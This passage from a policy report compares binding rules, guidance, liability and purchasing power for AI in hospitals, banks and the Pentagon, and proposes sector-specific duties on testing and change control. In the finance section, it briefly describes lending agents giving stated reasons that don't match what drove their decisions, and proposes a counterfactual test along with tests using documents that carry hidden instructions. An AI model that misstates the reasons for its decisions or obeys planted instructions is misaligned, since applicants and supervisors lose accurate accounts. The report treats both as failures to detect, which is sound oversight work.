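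| Regime | AI developers covered in December 2026 | What the authority examines | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Makers that supply models in the EU | Documentation, and large-scale risks from the most capable models | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| DORA | None, except cloud companies that also supply models | Resilience of technology services to financial firms | Daily penalties for obstruction; an order to banks to stop using the supplier |
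| UK critical third parties | None, except cloud companies that also supply models | Resilience of specific services to financial firms | Enforcement action by the regulators |

DORA and the UK regime are mainly about keeping services running. An update that makes summaries less complete wouldn't interrupt service, so it might not concern the overseers. The overseers could still ask how a supplier tests and announces its updates, which would help banks. Under both regimes, a financial firm remains responsible for the risks from its suppliers.

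Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The law lists tasks such as bookkeeping and processing cheques, so it isn't clear how far it covers the maker of a language model.

### Medicine and defence

Medicine has no regime equivalent to DORA. The FDA and Europe's notified bodies deal with the company that makes the finished device, and they don't supervise a model maker just because many hospitals depend on its model. ISO 13485, the quality standard that American device makers must now follow, requires purchasing terms to include, where applicable, the supplier's agreement to give notice of changes that could affect the product. The FDA can enforce this requirement against the device maker, but not the model maker. If the hospital's summary tool counts as record-keeping and not as a medical device, even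 this requirement doesn't apply.

A British cyber-security bill introduced in November 2025 comes closest to filling the gap. It would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including healthcare. Like the financial regimes, it covers disruption and security, so it wouldn't establish whether a model's summaries are accurate.

Defence has no equivalent outside regulator either. The Pentagon controls its suppliers through contracts, purchasing rules and its own approval of new versions. It can also exclude a supplier it considers a risk, as it did with Anthropic. But if it excluded the maker of the command's model, the command would have to switch models, and it could learn very little from its tests of the old model about how well the replacement summarises intelligence reports.

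## Do binding rules work better than guidance, contracts or liability?

The case for binding rules is strongest where an AI error can kill someone who had no say in the system's use, as in medicine and war. It is weaker in commercial finance, where a careless firm often loses its own money. But a rule that nobody enforces may achieve little more than published advice. Much of the evidence on compliance comes from English hospitals and New York employers, both of which faced very weak enforcement.

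### Four premises

The argument for binding rules has four premises:

1. The people whom an AI system can harm usually can't inspect it.
2. Testing costs money, so careful firms bear costs that careless ones avoid.
3. Harm may come to light years later, or stay secret.
4. Money can't make up for some kinds of harm.

If these are true, complaints and lawsuits won't protect people well enough, and an authority should require evidence of safety before anyone uses the system.

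The first premise clearly holds for patients and for people under a drone. A hospital could test a sepsis alert for its patients, but many American hospitals don't check their predictive models. The premise is weakest in professional trading, where a fund that buys trading software usually bears the loss if the software fails and can afford to test it first.

Suppose two companies each sell a sepsis alert to 100 hospitals, and one of them spends $2 million on a clinical trial. It has to charge each hospital $20,000 more to recover the money. If hospitals can't tell which alert is better, many will buy the cheaper one. A rule that requires both companies to run a trial removes this disadvantage. The problem is smaller when carelessness hurts the careless firm itself, as with a bank that lends to people who can't repay. But Knight Capital traded without basic controls even though its own money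 was at risk. In defence, a careful supplier loses out only if the Pentagon prefers a faster one.

Harm can also stay hidden for years. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from health software, including a coding error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates the risk of heart disease. The error lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in England's breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. Neither fault involved machine learning, but a model that drifts could be just as hard to notice. Trading losses, by contrast, can appear within minutes. Regulators may also miss faults before sale, so hidden harm is at least as strong a reason for monitoring as for prior approval.

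The premise that harm cannot be compensated afterwards is weakest in finance. A bank that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it later with interest, but nobody can compensate a patient who has died of untreated sepsis. In finance, the premise applies mainly to failures so large that no firm could pay for the damage.

Even if all four premises hold, an authority must still be able to recognise an unsafe system and be willing to act against it. This is a particular problem in defence, where the Pentagon would mostly have to enforce the rules against itself, even though the people at risk have the least protection of their own.

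### Delay, outdated rules and small firms

Reviewing products before sale can lead to deaths, because patients wait longer for products that work. Suppose a good sepsis alert prevents 20 deaths a year, while a bad one causes 40 a year and would stay in use for three years before anyone noticed. A one-year review would lead to 20 deaths if the alert is good and prevent 120 if it is bad. If reviews are always correct, a one-year review saves lives overall only when more than one alert in seven is bad. For a three-month review, the threshold is one in 25.

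A lot therefore depends on how many bad products companies would sell without a review. The FDA's reviews of radiology software suggest that poor testing is common, but the share of harmful products could still be below one in seven. The objection is still strong against slow reviews but much weaker against quick ones.

Rules can also go out of date, as can guidance. A law from 2011 that specified how to test a credit model would be of little use for testing a chatbot. American regulators took 15 years to replace their guidance on bank models, and the new version leaves out generative AI.

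A rule lasts longer if it specifies a result instead of a method. The SEC's rule on order limits, for example, makes sense whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent places the order. Such rules work less well when the result is hard to define, as with "appropriate levels of human judgment". A legal route for product updates may not solve the problem either, since few makers of AI medical devices use change control plans.

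The objection is strongest against detailed statutes, which only a legislature can amend. Basumallik and colleagues find it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds for the Pentagon's AI models, because thresholds in a statute can quickly become outdated and are hard to change. An agency with enough staff can usually change its regulations faster.

Small firms also complain that the cost of producing evidence takes a larger share of their sales. If the evidence for one product costs $500,000, that is 1% of annual sales for a company that sells $50 million a year, but half for one that sells $1 million. The smaller company may give up even if its product is better. But an exemption based on size is hard to defend, because a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous when a small company made the alert system. Public money for testing would help more, though some small firms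 would probably still leave the market, leaving hospitals dependent on fewer suppliers.

### The Pentagon's argument for speed

In war, an enemy can take advantage of delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this argument in the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly are greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. He ordered officials to:

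- make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release;
- remove "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and contracting;
- approach decisions about risk "as if we were at war";
- set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not found in statute;
- fund AI projects mainly according to how much people use them and how they affect missions.

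The argument can be sound even when an update might fail. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage, and a loitering munition now recognises only 60% of tanks. An untested update would raise this to 85% if it worked, but has a one-in-five chance of recognising none. On average, the update would find 68% of tanks, so troops under attack should probably take it. Testing it for a month would leave them with the worse version in the meantime.

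If the faulty version attacks buses or friendly vehicles instead of missing tanks, better performance against tanks doesn't make up for the deaths, and troops may stop using a weapon they can't trust. Hegseth doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure when he compares the risks.

Slow adoption also delays benefits away from the battlefield. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the examples of drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Errors in these tasks are less likely to kill someone than errors in targeting, so the Pentagon could adopt AI quickly for them and still test targeting software thoroughly. Adoption of general tools is no longer slow. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that daily users of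 the Pentagon's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by rate of adoption rather than reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include reliability. But he set a deadline for deploying new models without limiting their errors.

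The case for speed remains strong when troops urgently need a system, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already includes a waiver for such cases. But an urgent need in one operation doesn't justify weaker testing everywhere.

The Barrier Removal Board also shows what a statute adds. The board could apparently waive parts of the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, because the manual is internal policy, but it couldn't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons.

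### Safety standards in English hospitals

Critics also argue that binding rules produce paperwork instead of safety. Experience with two standards for digital tools in England's National Health Service (NHS) partly supports this argument, although many NHS organisations did not produce the paperwork.

The first standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. A company that makes a sepsis alert must identify how the alert could harm patients, reduce those risks and set out the evidence in a safety case, which it can use for all its customers. The other standard, DCB0160, applies to organisations that use the product. Each hospital must produce its own safety case, assessing the alert's risks on its own wards, where staffing or equipment may differ from what the manufacturer assumed. A clinician trained in digital safety must carry out the assessment.

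In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital health tools they used and how many of those tools had these safety cases. The tools included ordinary software as well as AI. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 reported using a total of 14,747 tools, which counts a product once for each organisation that used it. Fewer organisations could say whether their tools had safety cases.

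| Safety cases | Share of tools | Tools with usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Hospital's or other user's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because different organisations answered different questions. At the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools had both safety cases.

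Having or lacking a safety case does not prove that a tool is safe or unsafe. Oskrochi and colleagues note that some organisations adopt another's safety case without adapting it, or fail to update their own after the system changes. The figures are also self-reported, and organisations disagreed about what to count. Some large hospital groups listed three tools and others more than 1,000.

The low rate is also weaker evidence against binding rules than it seems, because the standards were not fully binding. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations only have to "have regard to" them, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Parliament has since created a power to make such standards compulsory, and in February 2026 it extended this power to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these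 powers when it revises the standards. The current versions date from 2018 and don't adequately cover AI.

Enforcement was weak too. No central body monitored compliance, and in August 2026 BMJ Group reported that such monitoring was still not routine. The survey can't show whether a stronger duty or stronger enforcement would have helped more, because every organisation was under the same weak duty and the same weak enforcement. But 13 organisations, including one with 50 tools, reported full compliance, so compliance is possible.

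A stricter duty would also require more staff. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* describes a 2024 survey in which clinical safety officers said they had too little capacity for the work and too little support from senior leaders. If a hospital with one part-time safety officer suddenly had to assess 100 tools, it might well copy another hospital's documents.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

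New York City's Local Law 144 is binding, but employers can easily avoid it. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Breaches carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, though it doesn't concern medicine, lending or defence.

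For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily all break the law, because some may not have used such tools. The law also covers a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one relies on it enough to need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders can't check that judgment.

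Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The law doesn't ban a tool that does badly in its audit, but a published audit that revealed bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. That lawsuit could cost more than the fine, which at $1,500 a day would be $547,500 for a violation lasting a year.

The audits themselves are often weak. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Most reported no result below the 80% warning level. But many applicants hadn't stated their race or sex, and including them could change the result. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, so that the women's rate is 84% of the men's. It also selects ten of 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women, the women's rate would actually be 71% of the men's.

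The state's auditors also found that enforcement was poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes their report on the law's first two years. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

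*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers avoided automated tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It isn't clear that applicants benefited, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

New York City may soon provide better evidence on whether enforcement was the main problem. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. If the department finds many more breaches under the same law, lack of enforcement was a large part of the problem, but if employers instead declare more of their tools exempt, the wording of the law mattered more.

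### Two mandates on sepsis care

American rules on sepsis treatment show that the choice of measure also matters. In 2013, New York State began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report their death rates, adjusted for differences between patients. The state publicly identifies hospitals whose rates are higher or lower than expected, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*. *Decoding Sepsis* cites results from 183 hospitals, where adjusted mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months. The share of patients for whom staff completed the recommended three-hour set of steps rose from 53.4% to 64.7%.

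In late 2015, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began asking hospitals to document how they treat sepsis. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* compares the two years before and after this change, using 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Doctors ordered more tests for lactate, a sign of severe illness, but the study found no improvement in the share of patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice. The review *Sepsis* notes that hospitals may have to report up to 141 tasks for one patient, which can take three hours.

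The evidence is fairly clear that a mandate can change what staff record and test without helping patients survive. Similarly, if a regulator required the sepsis alert's maker to report only how many alerts nurses opened, the maker could improve that number without helping patients. The evidence is weaker that publishing death rates works and counting steps doesn't. The New York figures have no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and hospitals can also lower their in-hospital death rate by transferring very ill patients elsewhere.

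### Liability for harm

Liability has advantages over rules made in advance. A court doesn't need to foresee how a product will fail, and it can order a company to hand over internal documents. A company that harms nobody pays nothing. In principle, the threat of damages should persuade companies to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to test their products only if victims find out what happened and can prove it. Suppose a fault in a sepsis alert harms 100 patients, each with a claim worth $500,000, and a $10 million trial would have revealed the fault. The total harm is $50 million, so the trial is worthwhile. But if only five patients discover the cause and win, the company pays $2.5 million and saves money by skipping the trial. At least 20 patients would have to win before the damages matched the cost of the trial.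 A court could multiply the damages to make up for the missing claims, but it would need to know how many were missing.

Liability is most useful for harm that is visible and easy to trace, such as losses caused by a trading program. It does much less for rejected loan applicants and almost nothing for foreign civilians harmed in combat.

Courts are still working out when the company behind an AI tool is liable. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes two current cases. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can face discrimination claims over software that employers use. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether scoring job applicants makes a vendor subject to the federal law on consumer reports, which also covers credit reports. Companies may have to wait years for clear answers, and until then they won't know how much care the law requires.

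Binding rules can make liability work better. Oskrochi and colleagues think injured patients could use a missing safety case as evidence of reckless behaviour by the hospital. Without an agreed standard, each court has to decide for itself how much testing would have been enough.

### Insurance and purchasing

Insurers could in theory do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that must pay for missed sepsis cases has a reason to ask for test results and charge careless hospitals more. But it can refuse to cover the risk. American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Not every insurer will use them, and doctors' malpractice insurance is separate. A company without cover has more reason to be careful, but it may be unable to pay the people it harms.

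Contracts with vendors often leave a similar gap, because they cap the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. If a hospital pays $300,000 a year for an AI system and a court orders the hospital to pay an injured patient $4 million, it could recover at most 7.5% of that from the vendor. The vendor then has little financial reason to prevent rare but very serious errors.

Large buyers have more power, because they can refuse to buy a product without evidence of safety. The NHS officially advises against adopting digital technology that fails to meet the two safety standards. If every hospital followed this advice, suppliers would have to comply or lose most of their English customers. But Oskrochi and colleagues found no evidence of a manufacturer's safety case for about three-quarters of the tools. One organisation said it didn't ask for this document when buying, because suppliers "should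 provide this by default".

The Pentagon also has great power as a buyer, but Hegseth has used much of it to demand speed. His memo makes delivery of new models within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion", and AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". A supplier that wants stricter terms can refuse to sell. But when Anthropic insisted on two limits, the Pentagon excluded its products from defence work.

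## What would binding requirements have to cover in each sector?

The same nine duties would suit medicine, finance and national security, because similar failures have occurred in all three. The sectors differ more in what counts as good evidence and in who can review it. Each duty answers a failure that has already happened:

- Scope based on consequences: New York employers could decide for themselves that the city's hiring law did not cover their software.
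- Evidence before use: hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model before an outside test found that it missed 67% of cases at one hospital system.
- Independent review: the FDA had to put every application under one radiology code on hold, partly over performance testing, although many of the applicants were experienced.
- Change control: Knight Capital moved a piece of code without retesting the function that relied on it.
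- Monitoring: an error in heart-risk software lasted from 2009 to 2016.
- Incident reporting: about a third of 429 reports on AI devices lacked the detail to show whether the AI was involved.
- Access to records: Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to the limits in its contract.
- Power to stop use: Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its router ran for about 45 minutes.
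- Sanctions and remedies: no central body checked English hospitals' safety cases, and most of their digital tools had none.

The duties also depend on each other. An authority can't make good use of its power to stop a system if nobody reports incidents, and it can learn little from a report if the hospital or bank kept no logs.

The table covers the United States. The finance column is about lending, since brokers already have binding limits on their orders. In the last column, "binding" mostly refers to the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can waive or replace.

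| Duty | Medicine | Finance | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Binding for devices; missing for exempt decision support and general chatbots | Guidance for statistical models; missing for generative and agentic AI | Binding for autonomous weapons; missing for targeting software |
| Evidence before use | Binding for most AI devices | Guidance; binding for credit scores that use age | Binding for autonomous weapons |
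| Independent review | Binding for most AI devices; missing for tools that hospitals build | Guidance, with reviewers inside the bank | Binding, with reviewers inside the Pentagon |
| Change control | Binding for devices | Guidance | Binding for autonomous weapons |
| Monitoring | Missing for accuracy, unless a device's own conditions require it | Guidance; binding for credit scores that use age | Binding for autonomous weapons |
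| Incident reporting | Binding for deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Missing for wrong decisions | Missing as a central system for AI |
| Access to records | Binding for device makers | Binding for banks; missing for most model makers | Binding for some reports to Congress |
| Power to stop use | Binding for dangerous devices | Binding, but mostly tied to financial harm or a breach of law | Binding within the chain of command; missing outside it |
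| Sanctions and remedies | Binding for device makers; injured patients have to sue | Binding for breaches of lending law | Discipline within the forces; missing for most victims |

Medical AI is subject to strong but narrow duties, while banks mostly have only guidance. The EU's high-risk rules will fill many of the gaps for credit scoring from late 2027 and for medical devices from 2028. They won't cover older systems that remain unchanged, or military AI.

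### Medicine: local tests and decision support

The main change in American medicine would be to apply existing duties to more software. The developer of a decision-support program now judges privately whether the program is exempt from device law. A binding rule could require the developer to file that judgement with the FDA, along with the program's intended users, the data it analyses and the evidence that a clinician can check its advice. The filing would cost little and would give the FDA a list of products to inspect.

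The amount of testing should then depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether a doctor could realistically catch it. A program that compares a patient's results with a published guideline might need only the filing. A model that turns 60 items from a patient's record into a risk score would need evidence of accuracy, as a device does. The health secretary's power to bring exempt software back under device law is a poor substitute for these requirements, because using it requires evidence that the software is likely to cause harm, and makers of exempt software don't have to report harm.

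Hospitals would also have to test a tool on their own patients before relying on it. A hospital could run a sepsis alert on a year of past records and count how many confirmed cases it catches. Small hospitals would get a less precise estimate because they have fewer cases. If the alert catches 90% of cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 87% at a hospital with 600 cases and about 80% at one with 60.

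Small hospitals could pool their results with similar hospitals, but each would still need to check its own figures. If a broken data feed made the alert miss 40 of 60 cases at one of ten hospitals, the pooled detection rate would fall only from 90% to 84%.

The rule should require separate results for patient groups in which the tool may work differently, with the number of cases behind each figure. Fifty cases can be enough to show that a tool is failing a group, although they are too few to show that it is safe. If an alert catches 26 of 50 patients on immune-suppressing drugs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 39% to 65%, far below the 92% it achieves for everyone else. If a group is too small even for this, the instructions should state that performance for that group is unknown, and the maker should keep collecting cases after launch.

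The staged introduction the British commission on AI in healthcare proposed would also provide evidence from real use. To make the stages binding, ministers would need to specify what ends each one. For example, an alert for sepsis might move from five hospitals to 50 once it had caught a set share of 300 sepsis cases, and go back to five if that share later fell. Without such figures, a company could call any slow start to its sales a staged introduction.

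### Finance: agents, reasons and shared models

A rule for banks should start from what a system can do to customers or to the bank's money. Its duties would apply to any software that can approve, price or refuse a loan, freeze an account or send a payment, whether that software is a scorecard, a language model or a set of fixed instructions. The OCC's framework for its examiners already suggests this approach, and a binding version would close the gap that the April 2026 guidance left for generative and agentic AI.

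A lending agent may not give the same applicant the same answer twice, so it also needs some tests that a scorecard doesn't. The bank could run 1,000 old applications through the agent three times each. If the answer changes for 30 of them, about 3,000 people a year would get a loan or a refusal partly by chance at a bank with 100,000 annual applicants. The bank should also test the whole chain of agents together, using some documents that contain hidden instructions.

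#### Checking the reasons

Lenders already have to give accurate reasons for a refusal if the applicant asks. An agent can write a fluent explanation that doesn't match what drove the decision. A validator can test for this by changing the facts the agent cited. Suppose the agent refuses an applicant and cites eight months in the job and a missed payment. The validator changes these to five years and a clean record, then runs the application again several times. If the agent still refuses, the stated reasons were incomplete or false. If it now approves, the reasons are more credible, though such large improvements might have outweighed another reason it didn't give.

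A rule could require banks to test a sample of refusals this way every month and report the failure rate to their supervisor. It could also require banks to explain in the notice how each factor counted against the applicant, which Regulation B does not require.

#### Tests across the whole system

The supervisor would have to run the system-wide tests, because no bank can see the others' models. Banks would file their inventories, including the general-purpose model behind each product, and the supervisor would work out how much lending depends on each of those models. It could then send the same 1,000 invented applicants to every bank.

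Suppose each bank wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If the banks' errors are independent, a good applicant who tries three banks has a one in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If the banks use the same model and it makes the same errors at each bank, the chance is one in ten. Trading firms would need a joint exercise too, such as the stress test for an AI-driven market shock that the Commons Treasury Committee wants.

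Singapore's proposed guidelines cover much of what a single bank would have to do, but they aren't law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore also issues legally binding notices, so it could put the core duties in a notice and leave the detailed methods in guidelines, which it can revise more easily.

### National security: testers, waivers and reports

Military rules have to work even though most of the evidence is secret and the government uses the systems it regulates. Testers need security clearances, access to the model and its training data, and a director who doesn't need the system to pass. The Pentagon's operational test office comes closest to this, since its director also reports to Congress, but it has lost about half its staff. A statute could set a minimum number of AI specialists for the office, or reserve a share of each programme's budget for independent tests, so that a defense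 secretary couldn't weaken the testing requirement just by cutting the office.

In national security, binding requirements should cover any software that identifies, ranks or locates targets. A definition taken from the rules on weapons would miss much of this software. One stand-alone bill before the U.S. Congress defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon's directive does. That definition excludes programs that only give an officer a list of targets, so a statute would need to cover them separately.

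Waivers of the senior review should expire, for example after 60 days with one renewal, and Congress should be notified of them sooner than the current 30 days. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, contains a stricter rule for quantum computers. The Pentagon could not develop or acquire one until it had validated and verified the system. Each waiver would apply to one specific system, and Congress would receive a written justification within 15 days. It is hard to see why weapons should have the looser rule, since a weapon that doesn't work can kill the wrong people, while a faulty computer wastes money.

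The Pentagon should report to legislators how many systems it reviewed, refused, waived and stopped. These numbers could be public, with the details of each weapon in a classified annex. Reports on software that analyses Americans' data should also go to the intelligence and judiciary committees. Another bill before the U.S. Congress lists the House versions of both alongside the armed services committee.

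Congress probably can't rely on goodwill to get this information. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between lawmakers and the Pentagon. A duty to report also achieves little if nobody has time to do the work. The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI must give Congress a report by 31 January 2027 that includes a strategy for keeping humans in charge of decisions. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the deadline.

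### The 2027 defence bills

Two drafts of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would have turned parts of this list into law. The House subcommittee's draft would mostly have required the Pentagon to write new policy. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, along with standards for testing and human judgment. Liang notes that the Senate text largely follows a bill from two Democratic senators, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

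| Subject | House subcommittee draft, May | Senate committee bill, June |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | New Pentagon policy on "human involvement" | Systems must allow operators to supervise them; commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Means of termination | Left to the new policy | A way to intervene or end the operation, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Target-selection records | New policy on "auditability" | Records of the data and logic behind each selection |
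| Incident reports | A detailed programme, with protection for those who report | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The House draft has a broader scope. Its new policy would cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force, which would include the program that gives an officer a list. But the Pentagon would write that policy and could later change it, while the Senate's standards would last until Congress changed them. Combining the House's scope with the Senate's standards would be stronger than either draft alone.

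#### Supervision and termination

A provision by Senator Mark Kelly aims to ensure "ultimate human responsibility." *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The provision's phrase makes it harder for a commander to blame the software, but it doesn't give anyone more time to prevent a mistake. Even if a weapon allows supervision, nobody may be watching it.

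The requirement for a way to end an operation is easier to test, provided the rule specifies how much time operators must have to use it. An abort button is little use if the munition hits before most operators can press it. The statute could require the Pentagon to measure how long trained operators take to abort an attack and show that the weapon gives them more time than that. It should also specify what the weapon does if an enemy jams the radio link. For many weapons, the safest response would be to break off the attack.

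#### Records of target selection

To help an investigator, a record of a neural network's "data and logic" should include the image it analysed, the candidate objects and the score it gave each one, along with the software version and what the operator saw and did. The record can't include a chain of legal reasoning, because the network doesn't produce one.

A loitering munition also destroys its own memory when it hits, so it would have to transmit the record before the last few seconds, or at least send the final image and scores. If jamming makes that impossible, the Army would lose the evidence from the attacks where it is most needed. The launcher should therefore keep at least the mission settings and the version number.

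#### Incident reports

The House draft defines an AI incident to include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If a munition misidentified a school bus as a tank, the unit would have to report it even if the operator called off the attack.

Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation. Congress would get unclassified yearly totals and trends until 2031. The protection against retaliation is sensible because people hide mistakes when they are punished for reporting them. It would work better alongside a penalty for concealing an incident, as distinct from making an honest error.

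The draft has three other weak points. It requires "prompt" reports but sets no deadline. It requires a corrective plan only if a Pentagon official decides that the incident needs a department-wide response. The Pentagon must then confirm that the fixes are in place before it keeps using the system, but it doesn't have to show that they work. A new test on the kind of scene that caused the error would be a better condition.

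#### Nuclear weapons and civilians

The Senate committee's clearest rule is a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban doesn't cover using AI to choose targets for those weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited. Liang also finds the Senate text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

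Some advocates wanted the act to go further. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that Congress's proposals leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the 2027 act.

#### The final text

Negotiators released the final text of the US defence bill on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of its own bill and the version the House passed in July. The final bill authorises about $1.14 trillion and leaves out limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

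Several sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern testing and autonomy:

- section 212 deals with the operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports;
- section 217 provides for a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs, which the House subcommittee had proposed;
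- section 218 changes an alternative testing route for certain programmes, a subject that also appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026);
- section 226 sets requirements for the autonomy of uncrewed ships;
- section 234 creates a pilot programme on data security for AI systems.

These sections could make testing easier, but their subjects don't include stopping a weapon, recording how it chose a target or reporting AI incidents. The House draft had put incident reporting and AI policy in a later part of the bill, on cyberspace, so their absence from the part on testing doesn't show that negotiators dropped them. The House Armed Services Committee's summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology to accelerate, but one page is weak evidence about such a long bill. It is therefore uncertain whether the Senate's four main duties will bind the Pentagon. The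 bill also still needed to pass both houses and get the president's signature.

### One clause for three systems

A single clause on change control could apply in all three sectors:

> Nobody may rely on a changed version of a covered system until an independent reviewer has confirmed that it stays within the published error limits for its setting. Changes include new data, instructions, powers or conditions of use. The operator must record which version produced each result and stop using any version that exceeds the limits.

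The details would differ by sector. The figures below are illustrative, and a regulator would need evidence to choose real ones.

| | Hospital sepsis alert | Lending agent | Target-recognition tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new model, alarm threshold, data feed or type of ward | A new model version, instruction or power; a population stability index above 0.25 | Retraining; a new sensor, target type or terrain; a confirmed wrong target |
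| Evidence | At least 268 of 300 confirmed cases caught, with results by patient group | 1,000 old applications run three times, with no more than ten changed answers; a check of stated reasons | At least 90% of identifications correct on hidden images with realistic traffic |
| Reviewer | An accredited laboratory that the FDA assigns | The bank's validators, with results sent to its supervisor | Cleared testers from the operational test office |
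| Deadline | 30 days for the laboratory to decide | Ten working days for the supervisor to object | 72 hours for an urgent update, otherwise 30 days |
| Sanction | Daily fines and suspension of the alert | Suspension, fresh decisions for the people affected and a fine for each of them | Loss of permission to use the tool, and discipline for ignoring the limits |

For the hospital alert, catching 268 of 300 cases puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval just above 85%. If an update catches only 262, the lower end is about 83% and the hospital has to keep the old version. The hospital also keeps the old version if the laboratory misses its deadline, because a missing result isn't evidence that the update works. The vendor would pay the fine if it installed the update without review, and the hospital would pay if it switched the update on itself.

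The lending agent can have a different default. The bank may go ahead if the supervisor doesn't object within ten working days, because the bank can reconsider a wrong refusal later. The fine should depend on the number of people affected, not the bank's losses. At $2,000 a person, a bank that wrongly refused 500 applicants through an unreviewed agent would pay $1 million, even if the refusals had cost it nothing. The model's maker would also need to be required to tell the bank about updates, because the bank can't obey this clause without knowing about them.

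The target-recognition tool's approval should state where troops may use it. Suppose the tool recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. For at least nine in ten of its tank identifications to be correct, there must be at least one tank for every ten other vehicles. A commander could use it on a tank column in open desert but not beside a busy motorway. If even 72 hours is too long, the Army could ask for a waiver with an end date. Without a waiver, the Army would not have permission to use the tool if the deadline was missed.

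### Cost and small organisations

Much of the cost of a test set comes from establishing the correct answers. If a clinician needs 20 minutes to confirm each of 300 sepsis cases, the set takes 100 hours of clinician time. A laboratory could use the same set for several products and updates, as long as it kept the cases secret and replaced some every year so that developers couldn't gradually tune their products to them.

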